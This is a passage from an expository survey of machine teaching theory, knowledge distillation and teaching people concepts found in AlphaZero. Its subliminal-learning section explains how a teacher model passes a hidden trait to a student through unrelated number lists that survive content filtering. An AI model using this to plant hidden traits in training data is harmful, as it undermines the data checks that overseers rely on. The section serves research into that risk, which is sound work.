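We can learn little from these results about teaching people. People don't read a weight vector off an example to several decimal places, and 25 copies of one example would not teach a person more than the first few. Zhu and colleagues point out that artificial examples may look like nonsense to a human student, and that false labels raise ethical questions in education. Liu and Zhu cite an experiment in which people learned better from examples optimized for a model of human learners than from random examples, but this approach depends on having a good model.

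Even when the learner is a machine, a small mistake about how it learns can make it learn the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues describe a ridge learner with a single weight and a target weight of 1. The teacher believes that λ is 1 and shows the input 1 with the label 2. If λ is actually 2, the learner learns a weight of 2/3 instead of 1. No finite set of examples teaches the target exactly for both values of λ. A large input with its correct label is more robust, since the input 10 with the label 10 gives a weight of 0.99 if λ is 1 and 0.98 if it is 2.

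The teacher can also test the learner. If the learner that saw the false label predicts 2 for the input 3, its weight must be 2/3 and λ must be 2. The teacher can then correct the lesson. A teacher with a class of different learners cannot do this for each of them, and has to choose one set of examples that works best for the average learner or for the worst one.

### One example at a time

When a program learns by gradient descent and updates its weights after each example, the teacher has to choose a sequence, and can take into account how far the learner has come. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, start from what a single step does to the squared distance between the learner's weights and the target:

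new distance² = old distance² + η² · difficulty − 2η · usefulness.

Here η is the step size. The difficulty of an example is the squared length of the gradient it produces, which is large when the learner gets the example badly wrong. Its usefulness is how much the resulting step points towards the target. At each step, the teacher picks the example that most reduces the distance to the target.

Take plain linear regression, without a penalty. The learner starts at (0,0), the target is (3,4), the step size is 0.1, labels must be true, and no input may be longer than 1. The best input points straight at the target. It is (0.6, 0.8), with the label 5, and it moves the learner by 0.1 · 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the way. Showing it again covers a tenth of what remains. After 44 steps, the learner is within 1% of the original distance, and after 88 it is within 0.01%. The number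 of examples thus grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, as Liu and colleagues prove for several kinds of learner. (If false labels were allowed, the label 50 would take the learner to the target in one step.)

In this example, random inputs of length 1 with true labels also shrink the distance at a steady average rate, so the logarithm does not come from the teacher's choice of examples. The teacher shrinks the distance faster, and this advantage grows with the number of weights. With two weights, the teacher is about twice as fast as random examples. With 100 weights, the teacher still needs 44 steps to get within 1%, while random examples need about 4,800. Noise in the labels would make random examples even slower.

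The formula also explains why starting with easy examples can help. Early on, errors and gradients are large, so a difficult example can make the learner overshoot. Close to the target, gradients are small and usefulness matters more. When Liu and colleagues taught a program to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the teacher's rule picked clearly written digits first and ambiguous ones later. The order itself helped in tests on artificial data, where learners improved more slowly if they saw the selected examples in random order.

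This teacher needs access to the learner's weights, step size and input representation. Liu and colleagues also tried teachers with less information. One has access only to the learner's outputs and estimates each example's usefulness from how much worse the learner does on it than the target. Another represents inputs differently from the learner, so it trains a model to imitate the learner's outputs and chooses examples for that model. On the handwritten digits, the imitating teacher was almost as fast as the teacher with full access. The teacher that estimated usefulness did poorly with SVMs in one test, probably because its estimate was too loose.

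A follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), counts the teacher's questions as well as its examples. It finds that the total usually still grows only as a power of the logarithm of the precision. The exception is when the teacher can only select and rescale examples from a fixed pool and the learner's answers do not reveal its exact internal score.

### Learners whose class is unknown

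A teacher may not even know which concepts the learner considers possible. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, measured what this costs. Suppose the domain consists of the points

(1,2,3), (2,1,3), (2,3,1)

and their negatives, and the target is "all coordinates are positive". The learner looks at only one coordinate and places a threshold on it, but the teacher does not know which coordinate. A learner that uses the second one needs only (2,1,3) and its negative, because these are the points closest to zero on that coordinate. If the teacher leaves out (2,1,3), this learner may put its threshold at 1.5 and get that point wrong. Each of the other points is just as important to some learner, so the teacher has to show all six. With 1,000 coordinates, any one of the possible learners needs two examples, but a teacher who doesn't know which learner it has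 must show all 2,000.

The cost falls sharply if the teacher can quiz the learner between examples. In the method of Dasgupta and colleagues, the teacher gives every case a small weight and a random limit. In each round, it tests the learner on every case and repeatedly doubles the weights of the cases that the learner got wrong, until those weights add up to at least 1. Whenever a case's weight passes its limit, the teacher shows that case with its correct label. Cases that the learner keeps getting wrong are therefore the most likely to become examples. If the best teaching set has t examples, the average number that this method uses is at most

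(1 + t log₂(2|X|)) · (ln |C| + ln(1/δ)),

where |X| is the number of cases, |C| is the number of concepts in the learner's class, and δ is the chance that the method takes longer than promised.

For thresholds on a million integers, with δ at 5%, the bound is about 720 examples. A teacher who knew the class would need two, while one who neither knew it nor could quiz the learner might need a million. But there may be 41 rounds, each with a million quiz questions. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that this method suits machines better than people.

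Teaching is easier when the learner can report that it is unsure. The teacher asks about each case in random order and gives the label only if the learner is unsure, meaning that the concepts it still considers possible disagree on that case. For the threshold 370,000, this takes about 27 labels on average, but it still takes a million questions, and no method can avoid that without prior knowledge. For example, the learner's class might consist of "never" and "only case x", for some x that the teacher doesn't know. To convey "never", the teacher has to test or label every case to be sure that the learner is not wrong about one of them.

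The method can also shrink a training set. In one experiment, an SVM trained on 19 of 4,000 points came within one percentage point of its accuracy on the full set. From 60,000 handwritten digits, the method chose 4,445. All of this assumes that the learner can represent the target. Later work (SlidesLive talk, 2020) studies the case where it cannot and the teacher aims for the best available approximation.

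### Learners that misjudge examples

The learners so far apply their concepts without mistakes. Telle and colleagues drop this assumption and write γ(c, x) for the probability that the learner mislabels case x under concept c. The teacher should then avoid examples that are hard for the learner to check. Suppose the target is "ends in 7" and the teacher wants to rule out "is prime". The example "27 is a yes" would work, but a learner that mistakes 27 for a prime 10% of the time may fail to rule out "is prime". "13 is a no" is safer if the learner recognizes 13 as prime 99% of the time.

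With such a learner, no teaching set is certain to work. Telle and colleagues therefore borrow the "probably approximately correct" standard, but the uncertainty now comes from the learner's mistakes and not from the random choice of examples. Write L(S) for the concept the learner picks after seeing the set S, and c* for the target. The set is good enough if

P[ sim(L(S), c*) ≥ q ] ≥ p,

where sim is the share of cases on which the two concepts agree. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, for example, the learner must have at least a 90% chance of picking a concept that is right on 95% of cases. If the learner also has to apply the concept itself, sim counts the mistakes it makes in doing so.

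A version-space learner can lose the target through a single mistake, so Telle and colleagues propose a *prudent* learner, which counts how many examples each concept seems to fit and picks the concept with the highest count. Suppose two concepts disagree on two cases, and the learner misjudges the first case 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, whichever concept it is checking. An example using the first case gives the target the higher count with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. An example using the second case does so with probability 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64, and using both examples raises the probability to 0.89.

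More examples can lower a prudent learner's probability of success even when its error rates are below one half and do not depend on the concept, contrary to what Telle and colleagues conclude. For example, if the learner misjudges the second case 40% of the time, adding it to the first lowers the probability of success from 0.81 to 0.75. This happens because the learner gives an unreliable judgment as much weight as a reliable one. If it used the second case only to break ties, the probability would instead rise to 0.87.

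To see whether this describes a real learner, they tested GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, at its minimum reasoning setting. (Stronger models made too few mistakes to be informative.) The five concepts were the multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the cases were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. To measure the model's error rates, they asked it 20 times, for each number and each of the five divisors, whether the number is divisible by that divisor. They then taught it with a single number divisible by exactly one of the five, asking 100 times which of the five divisors it was.

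When the example was a number on which the model had made few mistakes, the teaching error was always below 10% and often zero. A teacher who ignored the error rates could easily have picked a number with a teaching error above 50%, and for some numbers it was 100%. Telle and colleagues also tried an automatic rule that looks for the example that appears to the learner to fit the fewest rival concepts. The rule chose 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 for the five concepts, and the model then answered wrongly at most 2% of the time.

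Some numbers with high error rates also worked, especially multiples of 5, perhaps because the model could spot the 5 without checking the other divisors. (Telle and colleagues illustrate this with 735, which is a poor choice because 7 divides it as well.)

This is a mild test, because asking which of five numbers divides 14 is almost the same as asking about each one separately. In a harder version, the model had to combine two examples. To teach "multiple of 7", for instance, the teacher used 35 as a positive example and 660 as a negative one, which rules out 5. With the automatic rule's example sets, the teaching error ranged from 39% for multiples of 11 to 100% for multiples of 17. Guessing at random among the five would be wrong 80% of the time. The error rates for single checks still partly predicted the results, but most of the difficulty now came from combining the examples, which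 the theory does not model.

Finding the best teaching set is already hard when the learner makes no mistakes, and mistakes add little to the difficulty. For a given set S, the teacher can calculate the probability of success in about |C|·|S|² steps. It works out, for each concept, how likely each possible count is, and then how likely an acceptable concept is to get a higher count than all the unacceptable ones. (This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which may not hold for a model that repeats the same misconception.) Trying every set of at most k examples takes on the order of

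k³ · |C| · |X|ᵏ

steps. For 1,000 concepts and 1,000 cases, this is about 8 billion steps for two examples and 10²⁰ for five. Telle and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can get rid of the k in the exponent. To find the smallest set that meets given values of p and q, they try all 2^|X| sets of cases, and under a stronger assumption no algorithm can do substantially better. Their proofs use learners that never make mistakes, for which the task becomes the hitting-set problem.

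### Whether language models reason about the learner

Language models increasingly act as tutors, and a tutor has to infer what the learner does not know. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. In their task, a learner moves down through a network of nodes and collects the reward at each one, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection. In one example, the learner earns a total of 4 and ends at a node worth 1, although the node before it also leads to one worth 3. The learner evidently does not know about that connection, and revealing it raises the total to 6.

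Harootonian and colleagues compared the models' choices with several formal strategies. The ideal teacher infers from the path what the learner probably doesn't know, and reveals the connection with the highest expected benefit. A simpler teacher ignores the learner and reveals the connection between the most valuable points. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The ideal strategy best described what most of the models did. People were more divided, with some reasoning about the learner and others relying on shortcuts.

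Next, the researchers asked the models to mark three connections that the learner probably didn't know, and then to choose one to teach. In an earlier study, this exercise had made people better teachers, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve. When the models had to mark the most valuable connections instead, several taught worse afterwards.

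A model that fits the ideal strategy well may not represent the learner's knowledge. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that it could have learned a shortcut that leads to the same choices. The task also simplifies the learner, which always takes the best path it knows.

Real students make mistakes, often systematic ones, and a tutor has to recognize them. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, trained language models on artificial examples of faulty reasoning. The models became better at predicting the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to, and at inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model meant to imitate a student with one misconception also needs some correct examples in its training (a 25% share was enough), or it applies the misconception to problems where it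 doesn't belong. A model that learned ten misconceptions at once, as a tutor might, did not need the correct examples.

The learner can also help correct the teacher's idea of what it believes. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a robot learning a person's preferences tells the person what it has understood so far. It chooses the statement that will do most to correct the person's idea of its beliefs, so that the person can choose the next example to suit what the robot actually believes.

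## Training a smaller model from a larger one

To distil a language model, engineers collect a large set of inputs, run the larger model (the teacher) on them, and train the smaller one (the student) to give the same answers. They rarely look for the smallest possible set of examples. The student may be trained on billions of examples, and each one can contain much more information than a yes-or-no label.

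### What the teacher passes on

A *hard label* is the teacher's single best answer. Suppose a teacher that classifies pictures gives one picture a score of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "car". The hard label is "cat". A *soft label* is the full list of probabilities, which the teacher calculates from its scores z by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The number τ is the *temperature*. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and at τ = 3 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The soft label also shows that this cat looks more like a dog than a car. A higher temperature gives that information more weight in training, but it doesn't always help. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best language models at τ = 1 (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025).

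A *reasoning trace* is the text in which a teacher works through a problem before answering. The student learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, so a trace of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 hard labels, many of them for intermediate steps. Seeing these steps can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, if it can carry out each step.

A student trained on traces is trained to continue the teacher's text but later has to continue its own, including any mistakes. To address this weakness, *on-policy distillation* has the student generate the text and the teacher supply a soft label for every token.

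### What a soft label is worth

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked out how much soft labels help in a simple case. Teacher and student both compute a weighted sum of the inputs and answer yes if it is at least 0. The teacher's soft label for an input x is

y = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)),

where w is its list of weights. The student can run this formula backwards, because ln(y/(1 − y)) = w·x. If the teacher's weights are (1,2), it labels the input (1,0) with 0.731 and the input (0,1) with 0.881. Running the formula backwards gives 1 and 2, which are the weights. The hard labels for these inputs are both yes, which also fits the weights (5,1), and those give the wrong answer on (1,−1).

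Each soft label gives one linear equation in the student's weights, so d random inputs determine all d weights. Phuong and Lampert proved that gradient descent finds these weights, so a student trained on d or more examples matches the teacher on every input. Random inputs labelled with the teacher's actual outputs are enough here, whereas the teachers that Liu and Zhu studied had to construct their inputs and sometimes give false labels. The counting limit doesn't apply because the labels are exact real numbers.

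With fewer than d examples, the student learns only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions it has seen. If it sees only (1,0), it learns the weights (1,0). More data never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's, and this leads to a bound on the expected error after n examples:

error ≤ p(β) + p(90° − β)ⁿ, for any angle β from 0° to 90°.

Here p(θ) is the share of inputs at an angle of at least θ from the line along the teacher's weights. If at least one training input lies within 90° − β of that line, the student's weights lie within 90° − β of the teacher's. The student and teacher then agree on any new input within β of the line, because the two angles add up to less than 90°. The student can therefore err only if the new input is at least β from the line or all n training inputs are at least 90° − β from it. If every input lies within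 60° of the line and a fifth of them lie within 30°, the error after 20 examples is at most 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, regardless of the number of weights.

When d is large, inputs with no preferred direction are nearly perpendicular to the teacher's weights, so the bound is almost useless until n reaches d. The theorem also assumes that the student can represent everything the teacher can.

### When copying is cheaper than learning

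*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies distillation from one kind of model into another, such as from a neural network into human-readable rules. *PAC-distillation* requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the student disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction ε of cases. The distillation algorithm can use the whole teacher, including its weights, whereas an ordinary learner sees only labelled examples.

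Querying a trained network can take far less computation than learning the same rule from examples. Suppose the answer depends on only 5 of 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, as in a sparse parity. Researchers conjecture that finding those five from noisy random examples takes on the order of 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ steps. Someone with a network that already computes the rule can instead take two inputs that produce different answers and use queries to repeatedly halve the set of positions where they differ. About ten queries isolate one position that changes the answer. Finding all five and working out the rule takes on the order of 150 queries and no random examples.

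*Decision trees*, flow charts of yes-or-no questions, are harder to extract. If the learner can only query the network, the problem is still NP-hard. Boix-Adserà's method looks inside the network and assumes that a weighted sum of the network's internal values can express each partial path through the tree, such as "input 3 is a yes and input 8 is a no". It tests the shortest paths first, extends only those that pass, and builds the tree from them. On networks trained to compute random trees, it recovered the trees after testing a very small fraction of the possible paths. Whether a learner could match its speed from examples alone is an open question, according to *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

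Boix-Adserà also counted examples, ignoring computing time. If the student's class can match the teacher as closely as anyone asks, and the cases can be listed one after another, then

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

random cases are enough. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, that is 300 cases, whatever the VC dimension of either class.

The proof works like this example. The teacher's concept is "never", which is false for every whole number, and the student can represent only concepts of the form "is greater than i". None of these equals "never", but the student can draw 300 random numbers and set i to the largest, so that it is wrong only on numbers above i. If those numbers made up more than 1% of cases, all 300 draws must have missed the top 1%, and the chance of that is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

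On a finite domain, the condition implies that the student's class contains the teacher's concept, so the student needs no examples. It may still need a very long time to find the concept in its class.

The result is very different if the student can only approximate the teacher. Suppose a million cases come in 500,000 pairs. The teacher answers no to every case, while every student concept answers yes to exactly one case in each pair. The student knows all the teacher's answers but must get one case in each pair wrong. It does best by getting the rarer one wrong, and it has to learn which one is rarer from random cases. Boix-Adserà's lower bound implies that coming within one percentage point of the best student concept's error rate can take at least 250,000 cases.

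### Better teachers and worse students

When the student can only approximate the correct concept, a more accurate teacher can produce a less accurate student. Suppose there are ten equally common cases and the student can represent only two concepts. Concept A is wrong on cases 1 and 2, and concept B is wrong on cases 3, 4 and 5. One teacher is wrong only on case 3. It disagrees with A on three cases and with B on two, so a student that imitates it as closely as possible picks B and gets three cases wrong. A worse teacher, which follows A, makes two mistakes, and so does its student.

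Busbridge and colleagues measured this *capacity gap* in language models. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on up to 512 billion tokens. They scored each model by its loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. Lowering the teacher's loss improved the student up to a point, then made it worse.

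The formula they fitted splits the student's loss into two parts:

student's loss = teacher's loss + the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher.

A better teacher lowers the first part but raises the second, because it is harder to imitate. The turning point depends on how the teacher's loss compares with the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The student's size is therefore not the only factor. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a student that trains for longer can make use of a better teacher.

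In these experiments, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation when given enough data or computing power. Distillation was more efficient only when the student's budget was modest and the teacher already existed or had other uses. The PAC-distillation theorems do not include the resources needed to train the teacher.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found a similar gap with reasoning traces. Their teachers solved 7,500 mathematics problems, and students of different sizes trained on the solutions. One comparison used two teachers of 32 billion parameters, one of which wrote long, reflective traces and the other short ones. Another used teachers of 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores are average percentages over five mathematics tests for students from the Qwen2.5 family.

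| Student's parameters | Short traces | Long traces | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

The pattern for long traces is fairly clear, but the evidence against large teachers is weaker because only the smallest student did much worse with one. Differences of less than a point mean little because one of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single problem on it moves the average by 0.7 points. The scores compare two ways of training, so they don't show that any student became worse than it was before training.

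Newer work suggests that size is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. But a teacher with 4 billion parameters was also a poor choice for a student with 14 billion, and teachers from an unfamiliar model family often did badly. No simple rule predicted which pairs would work. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the capacity gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect how people would use these models.

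### Making the teacher easier to follow

Most remedies give the student a target it can match, and shorter traces do this directly. Li and colleagues got better results by mixing one part long traces with four parts short ones. Their 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 with this mixture, compared with 43.4 for short traces alone and 40.3 for long traces alone. A similar mix of solutions from a large and a small teacher scored 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone. The researchers chose the proportions by average test score, which probably inflates the mixtures' results a little.

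Another remedy is to distil the large model into a medium-sized one, which then serves as an intermediate teacher for the small one. In the example with ten cases, the teacher that follows concept A is the intermediate teacher, because it has already reduced the problem to something the student can represent. The extra stage can also add errors. If the medium model disagrees with the large one on 3% of cases, and the small model with the medium one on 4%, the small and large models can disagree on up to 7%. The small model's best approximation of the medium model may also not be its best approximation of the large one. Boix-Adserà points out that a series of good approximations doesn't reliably produce a good approximation overall when the student can't match its teacher.

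A student can also train on *successive checkpoints*, copies of the teacher saved at different stages of its own training. This could help the student learn a parity on 3 of 100 positions, for example. No single position predicts a fully trained teacher's answers, so a student that trains only on those answers has to search through triples. A half-trained teacher is less accurate, but if its soft labels correlate slightly with each of the three positions, the student can find them by checking the 100 positions one at a time. It can then learn how to combine them from later checkpoints.

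Some recent methods adapt the teaching to the particular student. *PACED* (2026) gives most weight to problems at the edge of what the student can do. It also has the teacher rewrite an expert's solution in its own words, which makes the text more natural for a student from the same model family. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) adjusts the teacher before distillation starts. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) checks whether a trace suits a student by showing the student the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often the student can finish it. This resembles quizzing a learner whose class the teacher doesn't know, except that it tests whether the learner can use the example.

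### A thousand examples

Two projects seem to show that about a thousand reasoning traces are enough to train a model to reason well. *s1* (2025) collected 59,000 candidate examples and kept only 1,000. *LIMO* (2025) also used a small set of carefully chosen solutions.

The traces may have taught the model a new skill or led it to use one it already had. *LIMO* attributes the result to knowledge from earlier training, which a few examples "activate" once the model has room to write out long solutions.

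The counting limit can't settle this, because a thousand traces, each several thousand words long, hold millions of bits in total, enough to describe a complicated skill from scratch. Li and colleagues' results are more informative and mostly support *LIMO*'s view. The same long traces that helped a large student did little for small ones. Small models with extra mathematics training had less trouble learning from them, which suggests that the traces build on knowledge the student must already have. The tokens whose ranking changed most after training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". A model that has learned to write "wait" may have learned to check its work, using abilities it already had.

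This evidence isn't conclusive, because small models may also be worse at acquiring new skills. The distinction also isn't always sharp. A student that could already do every step of a solution, but never put the steps together, has arguably learned something new when it does. Measuring how often the untrained model solves the same problems over many attempts would help. If it sometimes succeeds, the examples have probably made an existing skill more reliable.

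The two views have different implications for the teaching dimension, which depends on the learner's class as well as the concept. If earlier training left the model with a few hundred ways of tackling a problem, including careful reasoning, a small teaching set is to be expected because this student had little left to learn. A learner without the same background might need far more examples. If the traces taught the skill from scratch, then reasoning itself has a small teaching set, which would be much more encouraging for people hoping to learn from machines. The figure of 1,000 is only an upper limit for one student and one way of training, since neither project tried to find the smallest set that works.

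### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Everything so far assumes that a student learns only what its examples show. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception, *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers and separators, and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of these. They then asked the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers from a teacher that had been told it loved wolves, the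 figure rose to as much as 50.4% when training and testing both used the model's standard opening instruction, and as much as 97.9% when both used an instruction that called the model ChatGPT.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change to those weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how sensitive the model's outputs on some input are to each weight. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ (up to a constant factor). To see how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

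Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so if the steps are small, no input can move the student away from the teacher's change, Δ. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, Δ is the direction in which the trait grows fastest, so the student's trait also grows or stays the same. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similar argument for models that also process images.

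A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this happens. Its liking for cats is a + b, and the number it writes is a. The teacher and student both start at (0,0). Training the teacher to like cats moves it to (1,1), so its liking is 2 and it writes 1. Training the student only to write 1 moves it to (1,0), which raises its liking for cats from 0 to 1. If the student starts with different weights from the teacher, at (3,−3), its liking is also 0 at first, but learning to write 1 moves it to (1,−3) and lowers its liking to −2.

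*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) includes a version with handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and six spare outputs with no task. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only on random noise to match the teacher's six spare outputs. Over a wide range of settings, the student recognises digits almost as well as the teacher, because both groups of outputs depend on the same earlier layers. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adds that more spare outputs transfer more of the teacher's change to the student, and that noise works better than real images because it probes more of the network.

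The theorem allows for zero transfer, which sometimes occurs. Zhang and Chen also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and had students match only its answers about digits. A small, simple network picked up the confusion at 41% of the teacher's rate, but two networks designed for images picked up practically none. The theorem covers only one training step, but Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that the student's steps kept pointing weakly towards the trait throughout training in a digit experiment.

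Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief and colleagues got it only with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the questions. Students that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the standard opening instruction from their training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect when all the weights of three models were trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that various ways of restricting how much a student can change made the transfer stronger. They suggest that these restrictions may favour simple changes, and that adopting the teacher's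 trait may be a simple way to reproduce its numbers.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also showed that teacher and student need not share a starting point, although sharing one helps a great deal. They counted the runs in which a biased teacher's student had a stronger preference than every control student, whose teachers had no bias.

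| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

These students trained on number lists. When students instead wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's soft labels, animal preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model for teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. One obvious route is that soft labels can include a probability for "bear" even where the text mentions no bear. Removing the animal names from the labels sharply reduced the transfer.

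It is less obvious how number lists transmit a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies as in its answers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one model family and 5% to 36% in another. Earlier experiments on larger models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models. The trait may also change during transfer. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student's liking for similar animals, cities or colours also rose, often by more than its liking for the teacher's favourite. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, found that a preference acquired from numbers also affected the pictures drawn by an image generator that used the student to read its prompts.

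A list of numbers is equally consistent with loving wolves and not caring about them, so a version-space learner would learn nothing about wolves from it. A student trained by gradient descent also picks up evidence about the teacher's weights, and those weights affect everything else the student does. Their shared weights act as an implicit code. Checking that each example is true and on topic, as Nief and colleagues' filter did, therefore doesn't limit what a set of examples can teach such a student. A person shares no weights with the model, and so could read the same lists without coming to like wolves more.

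## Teaching people what a superhuman system knows

People learning from a stronger model depend much more on good examples and explanations than a small model does. A person has time for a few dozen examples, while a small model can train on millions and may also share weights with its teacher.

Michie's 1988 criterion provides a way to measure whether they have learned anything. As Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, describe it, a weak learning system only gets better with data, while a strong one also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong system makes people better at the task than they would have become by studying examples on their own. To test for this, researchers teach two groups of people and compute

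E = average score with the machine's explanations − average score with examples alone,

using new cases for the test. A system meets the criterion only if E is reliably above zero. The comparison with self-study is essential because people improve with almost any practice.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to teach people something that only a machine had learned. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

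Schut and colleagues define a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations, written as a list of numbers v. This direction also gives a yes-or-no rule of the kind used in teaching theory. A position is an instance of the concept if, at every step, the continuation AlphaZero selects scores higher along v than one it rejected.

To find v, they start from a position and compare the two continuations. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations t moves into the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those t moves into the rejected one. They then solve

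minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of v. Keeping this sum small tends to make most entries zero, so the concept involves only a few of the network's units. The problem is convex, which means that standard software can reliably find the best solution. (As written, v = 0 satisfies every constraint, so a working version must require the preferred line to win by some margin.)

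Suppose a layer has three units, and the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by (2, 1, −1) after one move and by (2, −1, 1) after two. With a margin of 1, the constraints are

2v₁ + v₂ − v₃ ≥ 1 and 2v₁ − v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1.

Adding them gives 4v₁ ≥ 2, so v₁ is at least 0.5, and the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0). The second and third units also differ between the lines, but not consistently, so their weights are zero. The real layers have up to 16,384 units, and the researchers used several rejected lines for each position to reduce noise. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

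The researchers found promising positions without any human labelling, by looking for ones where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger one to score about 61% in a match. An idea that separates the two versions probably emerged late in training.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching. Some represent ideas that every chess player knows, and others apply to a single position.

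To select the teachable concepts, Schut and colleagues collected *prototypes* of each one, which are positions where AlphaZero's plan fits v. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. Training the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. For some concepts, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed at least 10,000 rounds of ordinary training to reach. Testing for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

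The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games into the network. In the layer they mainly studied, the activations covered 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. They tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Human games express the surviving concepts poorly, at least as AlphaZero's network represents those games. Some players may still know these concepts but seldom have a reason to use them.

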